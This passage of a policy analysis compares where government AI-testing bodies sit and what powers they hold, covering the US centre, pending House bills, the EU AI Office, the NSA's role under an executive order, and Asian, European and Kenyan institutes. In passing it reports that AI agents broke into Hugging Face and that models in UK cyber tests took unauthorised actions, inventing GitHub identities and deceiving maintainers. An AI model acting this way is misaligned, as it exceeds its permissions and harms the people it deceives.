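Critics see the change as a loss of independence and worry that the White House could alter or tone down findings on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should handle such policy. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a result, but this would be very hard to detect because the centre no longer publishes.

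Others expect the centre to gain influence, arguing that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps more money. The British record supports this argument. A small unit several levels down in the Commerce Department can easily produce an alarming result that nobody with authority reads. The centre also has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release. If the White House is going to make decisions under that framework, its officials need to hear from the testers quickly.

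An institute can have both influence and independence, as the UK institute did when it published its findings on Mythos Preview. The US centre had stopped publishing and had no permanent director when it moved closer to power, so it had little standing of its own. If the optimists are right, the centre should get a permanent director and a larger budget in the coming months, and its tests should visibly lead to decisions. None of this had happened by early November, but the new arrangement was only weeks old.

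The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give key documents about the voluntary framework to a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project. The nonprofit had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office sent the letter of refusal. This early sign of how the White House handles information about the testing weakens the hope that moving the centre towards the White House will make its work more visible, though it doesn't show that the same office would suppress a test result.

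### Does NIST's new platform do the same job?

During these changes, NIST launched a separate evaluation project, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 27 July that the project will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. "Exclusive" presumably means that developers have not seen the test material, so a model cannot score well by memorising the answers during training.

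NIST already had two teams testing AI: the centre and the Information Technology Laboratory, which does most of the agency's work on AI standards. The laboratory runs one programme that evaluates generative AI across text, images, video and code, and another that helps organisations assess the risks and effects of the systems they use. The centre runs automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. The new platform will duplicate those tests if it grades models on similar subjects.

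The overlap is much smaller for dangerous capabilities. To find out whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, testers need early access to the model, permission to attack its safeguards, and advice from specialists in other agencies. The centre has agreements that provide these things, and a platform for grading models on a common dataset cannot replace those agreements.

Some duplication would be useful, since two teams that test the same ability separately can catch each other's mistakes. But both teams recruit scarce evaluators for the same agency. They could also divide the work, with the platform producing grades for the public and the centre working mainly for the government. That could be sensible if NIST chose the arrangement and explained it. At present it could come about by accident, because the centre's own reports have stopped.

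### Three bills with three different homes

In the summer of 2026, members of the House of Representatives produced three texts that would settle the question in law, each in a different way. Two would establish a centre, and the third would create a new office in the Commerce Department and leave out the existing centre.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
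|---|---|---|---|
| Date of text | 16 June 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 22 July 2026 |
| Who holds the duties | A centre inside NIST | A centre set up by the Commerce Secretary | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who chooses the head | The Commerce Secretary, through an Under Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary |
| Experts on special pay | At most 15 | No limit on numbers | No provision |
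| Regulatory role | None | Licenses outside assessors and refers cases for enforcement | Writes binding rules and licenses outside assessors |

None of the three appears to have become law by November 2026. The centre still had the name the administration had given it, rather than the one in either of the first two texts, and American developers were still taking part in testing voluntarily. The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft that its sponsors circulated for comment. The June text of the AI Security and Innovation Act has blanks for its sponsor and number. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in the House on 23 July.

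The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) stays closest to the original idea of a tester without powers. It would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST and specify that its director has no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. Developers would take part through voluntary agreements, and evaluations could be classified as well as unclassified, which would remove one of the centre's present limits. No government body, federal or local, could use information that a developer shared with the director to regulate the related activity. This clause addresses the worry about NIST's neighbours. It would also work if the centre were housed almost anywhere else, which weakens the claim that only a standards agency can win developers' trust.

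Under the bill, the director "may" publish an evaluation but doesn't have to, and can include a developer's information only with the developer's consent. This at least leaves the decision to the director rather than the Commerce Secretary or the White House. But the Secretary appoints the director, and the bill does not protect the director's tenure, so a director would think hard before publishing. The director must also avoid unnecessary duplication with NIST's existing AI programme, but the bill doesn't specify which team should give up the work where they overlap.

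The bill would let the Secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the usual civil-service rules on hiring and pay, and pay them as much as the vice president. That limit of 15 could be the bill's most damaging provision. The centre could hire other staff on ordinary terms. Fifteen specialists, a fraction of the UK institute's technical staff, might cover cyberattacks and one kind of weapon properly, but they would struggle to test several developers' models at once.

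The bill would expire after five years. Before then, the Secretary could study whether to move the centre to another Commerce agency or make it a separate agency within the department. The study is optional and would not cover whether the testers should be independent of the department altogether.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft by a California Republican and a Massachusetts Democrat, tells the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre but does not name NIST as its home. It mentions NIST's laboratories as organisations the centre should collaborate with, which suggests a separate body. The draft would help with hiring, because the centre could offer the same special pay to any number of experts. It would also remove the limit of 15 that NIST's own law sets for the agency.

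The draft gives the centre 27 duties, including testing models, but also detecting synthetic images, listing occupations that need AI training and examining how AI could help to combat fraud. A new body with so many tasks could easily neglect the difficult ones. The centre would also expire after three years, a short time to recruit a team, build secure facilities and persuade Congress to renew it.

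A more basic problem is that the draft mixes two roles. The centre would license the outside firms that audit developers and could refer matters arising from their audits to the Attorney General. Yet the draft, like the AI Security and Innovation Act, bars any government from using shared information to regulate the company it concerns. That bar covers everything developers and evaluators provide under the centre's list of duties, which includes receiving audit results, so the two provisions appear to conflict, and a developer's lawyers would notice this before the company handed over a model.

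Both texts would give the centre's director a place in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. This could provide most of the benefit that optimists expect from the new White House reporting line, while the staff continued to answer to their own director. But neither text gives the director a fixed term or limits the grounds for dismissal, so even if one had been in force in April 2026, it would not have prevented the director's removal after a few days.

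The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026), a bill from July, would move the duties again. It never mentions the centre and gives most of the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an office it creates with a single line in its list of definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, whereas the department's other Under Secretaries need a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. The new office would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety frameworks and on the licensing of assessors, but the bill gives it no staff or special hiring powers. Finding an Under Secretary and a few people who understand frontier models would alone take most of that time.

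The omission could have the benefit of keeping NIST's testers separate from the officials who write and enforce the rules, so developers could go on sharing models with people who have no power to punish them. But the Commerce Secretary would be in charge of both groups and could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model. Such an order ought to rest on the government's best technical evidence. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the new Under Secretary, but gives the government's own testers no part in the decision.

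## Should the testing be done by a regulator or a security agency?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model without asking the government's own testers. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Office can test a model, order its developer to fix it and impose a fine. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In the United States, President Trump instead gave the deciding role in a new testing scheme to the National Security Agency (NSA) in June 2026. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. The EU and NSA arrangements are only months old, so there is much more evidence about what they allow than about how well they work.

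### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of all general-purpose models, and heavier duties on developers whose models may pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could only ask them for information until 2 August 2026, when its powers to compel them began.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers under the EU AI Act that build on one another. Under Article 91, the office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model. If the documents are not enough, or if an expert panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model, which can include its source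 code. Under Article 93, the office can order the developer to reduce a risk and, in the worst case, to withdraw the model from the market.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would exceed €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines directly, whereas national authorities enforce the EU's data protection law, and critics say some of them are inconsistent and understaffed.

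The AI Office's powers suit an investigation better than a research programme. The UK institute built its series of results by testing new models simply to see what they could do. The AI Office needs a legal reason before it can compel an evaluation, so it could probably build a comparable series only if developers agreed to more testing than the law requires.

### Has the office used its powers?

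The office prefers to talk with developers before using its formal powers. In the year before August, it held technical discussions with them about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases that talks cannot settle. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after the powers began, mentions new channels for complaints and whistleblowers but no compulsory evaluation.

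A count of formal orders would be hard to interpret anyway. A low count could mean that the power is working, because developers who know the office can demand a model hand it over during talks. It could also mean that the regulator is too timid to issue orders.

The Commission's record with online platforms offers some guidance. It opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It fined none of them in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. In January 2026 it also used the law in a case involving AI, opening an investigation into X over sexually explicit images that people had made with its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

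OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face days before the AI Office's powers began, giving the office an obvious candidate for early action. An association of small technology companies complained that Europe had met the incident with "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. If so, the office has until about February 2027 to show developers that it will use its powers.

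The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office has no separate legal identity to keep its cases apart from the Commission's trade disputes. There is no public sign that the threat has changed an AI case, but the Commission will expect a similar reaction if it fines an American AI developer.

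### Strong powers and few testers

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, but only 38 worked on AI safety and another 34 on regulation and compliance. The UK institute, which cannot compel anyone, has more than 100 technical staff. The Commission has asked for 38 more people for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

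Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The office has a panel of 60 independent scientists, an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser, and contracts with outside testers. But the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, and the office's staff still have to judge whether outside tests are any good.

A regulator also has other work. The AI Office helps enforce rules that require deepfakes to be labelled and chatbots to tell users they are machines. A package of amendments to the Act expands the office's responsibility for AI products built by the same company as the underlying model. These duties affect far more people from day to day than a test for biological weapons does, and they are likely to generate more complaints. Unless the office protects its safety team's time, these duties will probably take staff away from evaluations.

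### Would developers tell a regulator less?

Companies may be less open with a regulator, because anything they hand over could later become evidence against them. Their lawyers would probably want to check each document, and their engineers would probably keep their doubts to themselves. However, there is little direct evidence that developers share less with the AI Office than with the UK institute.

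The EU has tried to reduce the problem by rewarding cooperation. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply with the Act. The Commission promises to trust signatories more and to send more information requests to other companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The office can also hold a structured dialogue with a developer before it orders an evaluation or a remedy. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk at that stage, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

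On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sent Anthropic a directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended public access worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a filing in the lawsuit over the government's testing rules. The bureau had never before used the authority behind the directive to control access to an AI model. It lifted the controls on 30 June. By early August, Anthropic had commented on a draft of the White House's testing framework and attended a meeting about the final version.

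So cooperation continued after a harsh order. But a company that has just had to switch off its best products can hardly refuse a White House invitation, and attending a meeting is very different from showing testers an unfinished safeguard.

A government could separate its testers from its enforcers, as two of the House texts try to do by restricting the use of shared information. The AI Office already has separate teams for safety and compliance, but both belong to the institution that imposes the fines. A strict barrier would reassure developers, but the enforcers would sometimes not know about a breach the testers had found.

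### What two Supreme Court decisions change

An independent regulator on the European model would be harder to build in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, constrain the independence and expertise of federal agencies and are likely to erode neutral technical oversight significantly. The argument is stronger for independence than for expertise.

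Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but since *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges must decide for themselves what the statute means. The decision did not stop courts from deferring to an agency's findings of fact, and it accepted that Congress can expressly leave some matters to an agency's discretion. A test result, such as a model completing a 32-step attack on a simulated network, is a finding of fact, so *Loper Bright* hardly affects the people who run such tests.

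An agency that acts on test results under an old or vague law runs a much greater risk that a court will reject its reading of that law. If Anthropic had challenged the June directive, a court would have had to decide for itself whether export-control law covers public access to a model, however confident the bureau was. Congress could reduce this risk for a new AI regulator by stating in the statute that the agency sets the technical thresholds.

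*Slaughter* bears more directly on independence. The case arose when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Congress has long used restrictions like this to protect regulators from presidents. If the Federation reads the ruling correctly, Congress can no longer rely on such a restriction to protect the head of an AI regulator.

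The ruling has little immediate effect on the US centre, which never had this protection, as its director's dismissal in April 2026 showed. It mainly prevents Congress from adding the protection later. Lawmakers could still require an institute to publish its results, or to send them to Congress and the president on the same day. Either requirement would make a finding harder to suppress, even if the president can dismiss the person who made it.

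The Federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. This would keep the tests at some distance from the White House. But the clearinghouse would be subject to direct government oversight, and a president who could remove its head would have some influence over which auditors it accredited.

### What Executive Order 14409 assigns to each agency

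American security agencies had access to frontier models before Trump gave them a formal role. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the NSA and the US centre both had Mythos Preview, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, did not. By May the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to press reports cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026).

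Trump settled much of this dispute on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, orders classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. A model that exceeds a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

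| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Builds the tests and the voluntary framework with the Treasury and CISA; its director decides which models are covered |
| Treasury | Shares that work; leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
| CISA | Shares that work; advises on which models are covered; helps civilian agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools |
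| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the tests, the framework and which models are covered |
| NIST | Advises on the tests and the framework |

The order states no role for NIST in deciding which models are covered, and it does not mention the US centre. The country's civilian testers can therefore help design the tests without having any say in how the NSA applies them.

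The NSA is the clearest public case of an agency testing models in secret, but not the only one. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages nuclear weapons for the Energy Department, had been testing its Claude models in a classified setting. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the defence and energy secretaries, the intelligence director and the NSA to work with industry on AI security, which could include joint testing.

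The order provides no new money. The Research Service notes that the agencies must rely on existing appropriations and that resources for the benchmarking work remain unclear. It also says the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to read. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains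 hidden* (2026). The administration later refused to give key documents to Protect Democracy.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies will run the reviews. They want models that are nearly ready for launch, and will keep them in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The developer's own staff may also face limits on using the model during the review. That rule would be unusual and valuable, because companies often use their newest models internally before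 anyone outside has tested them.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, including some of the models that worry US officials most, from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A Chinese company would be unlikely to volunteer a model to the NSA, but the agency could download and test an open-weight one without permission. Smaller American developers object to the exclusion because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

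Keeping the tests secret is easier to defend than keeping the framework secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a detailed test of hacking ability could help an attacker. Neither reason applies to the terms on which companies take part or to how officials choose trusted partners. Protect Democracy argues that companies left out of the programme cannot find out why, and that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen. It contrasts this secrecy with the response to the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI and two outside evaluators published long investigations within about six weeks.

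The June directive also weakens the assurance that testing is voluntary. The order explicitly rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licensing system, but the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days later under a different power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". That description goes too far if developers can refuse a review and still release their models, but outsiders can't check this without the text.

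### What a security agency adds

A civilian tester can measure how quickly a model breaks into a simulated network, and the NSA can compare that result with what foreign hackers already do. If the model finds a weakness that a hostile government has been using for years, it adds less to the danger than testers would infer from its score. A model that finds a new way into a military network is much more worrying, and only people with secret knowledge of those networks might recognise it.

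The agency also has staff with security clearances and computers cut off from the internet. Isolation has become more important since the UK institute's cyber tests. Nolan reports that models in those tests took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included inventing identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and deceiving people who maintain software there. A sealed network would have prevented the models from reaching those people, but the testers would have learned less about how the models behave online.

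A security agency can also act on its findings. If a test reveals a flaw in widely used software, the agency can help get the flaw fixed before the model is released. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the order created, had begun collecting such vulnerabilities by July.

### What a security agency leaves out

The NSA wants to use the models as well as test them. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wants "access to all the models". The article also cites press reports that the agency has used Mythos to test American military defences and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that depends on a model for its own operations has a reason to test it leniently, or to want the government's version to keep a powerful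 hacking ability.

The NSA also belongs to the Defense Department, which has been fighting Anthropic in court. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. The NSA has kept working with Anthropic under exceptions, but a developer might reasonably ask whether the department's testers can judge its models fairly. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute over export controls, so moving the testing into a security agency did not guarantee access when another agency intervened.

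The order's tests measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". They would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, or one that resisted human control but was not an unusually good hacker. The Energy Department's nuclear testers can cover one more danger, but the order does not assign anyone to assess a model as a whole.

Outsiders also learn less. The US centre was ordered to stop publishing while agencies put the new scheme into practice, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A programme centred on another agency thus made the centre's civilian work less public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a related weakness in the scheme. The NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models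 meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

The effect on foreign cooperation is less clear. In August it was uncertain whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and in September the White House held back models from British testers. But intelligence agencies already share secrets with their closest allies, sometimes more readily than civilian bodies do. Countries outside those arrangements would lose more, because they rely on published results.

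Britain gets some of the same benefits from a civilian institute. The NSA's British counterparts said in April that they had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They got this access without taking charge of the testing, and the institute later published its findings.

### A home in the Energy Department

One Senate proposal would put testing in the Department of Energy, which has deep expertise in classified work but is not an intelligence agency. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme there that offers classified testing. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them, and those that broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

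The department already tests models for nuclear risks, and its national laboratories have nuclear scientists, powerful computers and long experience of secret work. But it has less experience than the NSA of hacking foreign networks, and AI would compete for attention with its work on energy and weapons. The bill would also combine testing with the power to keep a product off the market, which would raise the same worry about candour as the AI Office does. Much of the testing would also be out of public view.

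Congress could instead bring classified expertise into a civilian office. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced by Mitt Romney and four colleagues, proposed an office in the Commerce Department to review cyber, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. Eight agencies, including the NSA, the Energy Department and its nuclear weapons agency, would each lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. The office could also hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules, more than three times the limit in the House's AI Security and Innovation Act.

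This design would cover more dangers than the NSA's tests and put a Senate-confirmed official in charge. The office would still be a regulator, because it would review models before release and check whether developers complied with the law. It would need larger loans of staff than the bill's minimum, because one nuclear specialist on a one-year posting could advise on a test but could not run a programme that has to examine every major developer's next model.

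## Can an existing research body, a university or a network host it?

A government with a small budget can add an AI testing team to a body it already has. The host already has a legal identity, a payroll, offices and perhaps laboratories, so work can start within weeks. Japan and South Korea chose public agencies or research institutes as hosts, Singapore chose a university, and France and India linked existing institutions. The evidence is best for Japan, where the government has published an unusually frank account of its institute's weaknesses.

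### Japan's institute inside a technology agency

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, called for an institute in December 2023, and the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened two months later. Its secretariat is inside IPA, a public technology agency that changed its English name this year from the Information-technology Promotion Agency to the Innovation Platform Agency.

Twelve ministries and agencies and five research or technology organisations take part in J-AISI's work, according to slides from J-AISI (2026). The secretariat comes under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy, and a steering committee chaired by J-AISI's executive director assesses its projects. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo. The conflict of interest looks small because an insurer doesn't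 build frontier models, but an institute that may have to test a model at a few days' notice would be better off with a full-time head.

J-AISI has about 30 staff, some of whom also work at IPA or the research institute RIKEN. It received ¥380 million from a supplementary budget for the 2024 fiscal year, or about £1.9 million at the exchange rate Japanese officials use to compare it with the UK institute. It has mostly written guides for companies on subjects such as red teaming, data quality, responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer.

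In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office judged that J-AISI could neither build its own evaluation tools nor evaluate models itself (*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan for strengthening J-AISI). J-AISI did not look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It also did not direct the national research institutes that have the relevant expertise, but only used what they produced. For example, the National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese language models, which J-AISI passed to other countries under its own name.

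The two bodies also describe J-AISI's software differently. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) presents a free evaluation tool, released in September 2025, as J-AISI's own work. The Cabinet Office describes a tool that automatically checks models for harmful output, and says that the electronics company NEC and others built it under contract and J-AISI published it in its own name. These are probably the same tool. Buying software is sensible, but the contractor's engineers gain most of the experience of building it.

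The Cabinet Office had a reason to be harsh, because the same plan would give it joint charge of J-AISI. But J-AISI's own account supports much of the criticism. J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for handling information, and says its layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. The different rules matter because a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model would want to know exactly who could see it and on whose computers.

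### What more money has changed

In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered ministers to aim for 200 staff at J-AISI, which Japanese officials say is the size of the UK institute. The supplementary budget for the 2025 fiscal year already included ¥8.8 billion to strengthen J-AISI, 23 times the earlier sum. That is roughly £44 million, or two-thirds of what the UK institute had for 2025/26. Some of it, however, pays for other subjects, such as the safety of robots that work alongside people.

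J-AISI cannot hire nearly as fast as its budget has grown. The Cabinet Office's roadmap plans for 60 staff by March 2027 and 100 (half of Takaichi's target) by March 2029. J-AISI is recruiting researchers and engineers itself, and the Cabinet Office has asked other ministries to lend it staff for a year or two. Of the 13 secondments under discussion in April, five were for work on industry guidelines, data quality and certification, three were for AI security, three were for running the organisation, and none was specifically for testing models. These officials will free the technical staff from paperwork, but many will leave soon after they have learned the job.

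The host's rules affect both pay and spending. J-AISI reports that limits on civil-service pay make recruitment harder. In *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, its response to proposals from the ruling party, Japan's Cabinet Office planned for IPA to change its salary system so that J-AISI could offer high and flexible pay. The new money goes from the Cabinet Office to the economy ministry and then to IPA. The Cabinet Office describes one programme for building guides and benchmarks in which IPA then contracts the work out to private companies. The Cabinet Office could simplify this route by becoming a supervising ministry, but that needs a change in the law. In July J-AISI's slides still showed the secretariat under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency.

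J-AISI seems to be shifting towards testing. In March 2026 it had six teams, none named for evaluation. By July it had three, including one for evaluation and research. The roadmap calls for a testing environment first, followed by assessments of whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons.

Access to models may be harder to get than money or staff. J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. The main terms the Cabinet Office lists are sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on where AI is heading. They don't include testing models before release, and J-AISI did not get Mythos Preview when Anthropic restricted access to it six months later. Japan's ruling party wants developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate their models before launch. To attract them, J-AISI will need to offer something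 they can't get from the UK or US institutes, most plausibly skill in testing models in Japanese.

### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea placed its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in November 2024. The host employs engineers to do research, so its usual work is closer to model testing than IPA's is. The South Korean institute also has a legal basis in the country's AI Basic Act, while the UK institute and the US centre have no basis in statute. That should make it harder for a minister to close or rename the South Korean institute. The legal basis helps much less with access to models, because the companies with the most capable ones are American and can choose which foreign institutes to work with.

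In May 2024 Singapore designated an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute, according to J-AISI. A university has researchers, students and computers, and it can usually hire specialists without putting them on civil-service grades. It also expects its researchers to publish, which suits work on test methods but is awkward when a developer wants a result kept secret. Few university buildings are suitable for testing a model on classified weapons questions.

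Singapore's institute has still done more documented testing than any other in this group. It helped lead all three joint exercises published by the international network of institutes, and it ran models in each. Japan's Cabinet Office groups Singapore with Canada and South Korea as countries that rely on open-source tools and the research community, whereas Britain and the United States built testing capacity inside government. Singapore's record suggests that relying on open-source tools and the research community can produce competent testers, at least for models that anyone can obtain.

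### Networks in France and India, and Canada's mixed design

France created INESIA, its national institute for evaluating and securing AI, in early 2025 without setting up a new legal body. INESIA links existing institutions, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and their staff stay with their own employers. This is the cheapest way to start, and it uses work the members have already done. In a joint exercise in February 2025, soon after INESIA began, France could contribute a cybersecurity benchmark it already used internally.

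A network's weakness is that its coordinator cannot easily give orders. If a developer offers access to a model for ten days, a member with its own deadlines may be unable to spare its best people. Japan has had this problem even with a formal secretariat. During the Cabinet Office's consultation this spring, a participant asked for a regular forum where the partner bodies could speak frankly to one another.

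India's institute uses a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small central office coordinates research done by universities and other partners. This is attractive in a large country with many languages, because the best people to test a model in Telugu are unlikely to work in the same place as the best people to test it in Bengali. But India does not belong to the international network, which tested models in Hindi and Telugu in 2025 without an Indian member institution.

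Canada has a small office in a ministry and runs its research through other bodies. The ministry can speak for the government abroad while researchers choose the methods. This design also lends itself to funding research rather than building a testing team. In July 2025, the Canadian and UK institutes announced a fund, which Japan put at about ¥3 billion, for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. There is no record of Canada running a model in a joint exercise.

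### What the smaller institutes contributed to joint tests

The ten members of the network have published reports on three joint exercises, which Adan and colleagues used to record what each institute did. In the November 2024 pilot, the United States, the UK and Singapore tested one of Meta's Llama models, and the report doesn't name the other contributors. The February 2025 exercise covered ten languages and some cybersecurity tasks. The last, in July 2025, tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking.

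| Institute | Main contributions in 2025 | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the multilingual tests and those on data leaks and fraud | 3 of 3 |
| Japan | Co-led the multilingual tests; translated the test set into ten languages | 1 of 2 |
| South Korea | Translated and checked results; tried different settings and model sizes | 1 of 2 |
| France | Supplied a cyber benchmark; wrote new tasks and tools for agents | 1 of 2 |
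| Canada | Translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi; helped analyse cyber results | 0 of 2 |
| Kenya | Wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation; analysed Kiswahili | 0 of 2 |

The kind of host doesn't predict very well how much testing an institute does. South Korea and France did language work and supplied materials in February, and by July they were running models themselves. Japan ran its own tests in February but has no recorded runs in July. Japan's February tests are partial evidence against the Cabinet Office's claim that J-AISI could not evaluate models, though running an agreed test on a public model is much easier than designing one for an unreleased model. The reports may also omit work by the smaller members.

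Their most valuable contribution was probably checking the automated scores. In February Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts through two models. An AI system scored the answers, and people who knew each language checked the scores. The automated and human scores differed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. In July the disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which model did the scoring, and for most kinds of risk it was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that tested only in English, or trusted the automated scores, would have missed these errors. Kenya's reviewers also found models that added a disclaimer in Kiswahili and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

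These exercises cannot replace access to unreleased models. The models named in the first two were Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, all open-weight. The institutes learned how to test together, but they could not warn their governments about a product before its launch. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise as of October 2026, so the smaller members had gone more than a year without a new public result of this kind.

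### Kenya and the limits of project grants

Kenya is the network's only African member. It is unclear how far it had set up an institute when it joined. Segun, Adams and colleagues wrote in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office, although Kenya had already taken part in a joint exercise. By November 2026 Adan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, reported that Kenya's institute had a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record that it had its own computing power.

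This affected what Kenya could do in July 2025. Its researchers wrote new tasks based on risks in their region, and the published report lists them as co-authors. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Nothing in the public record gives Kenya a right to rerun the test on a newer model.

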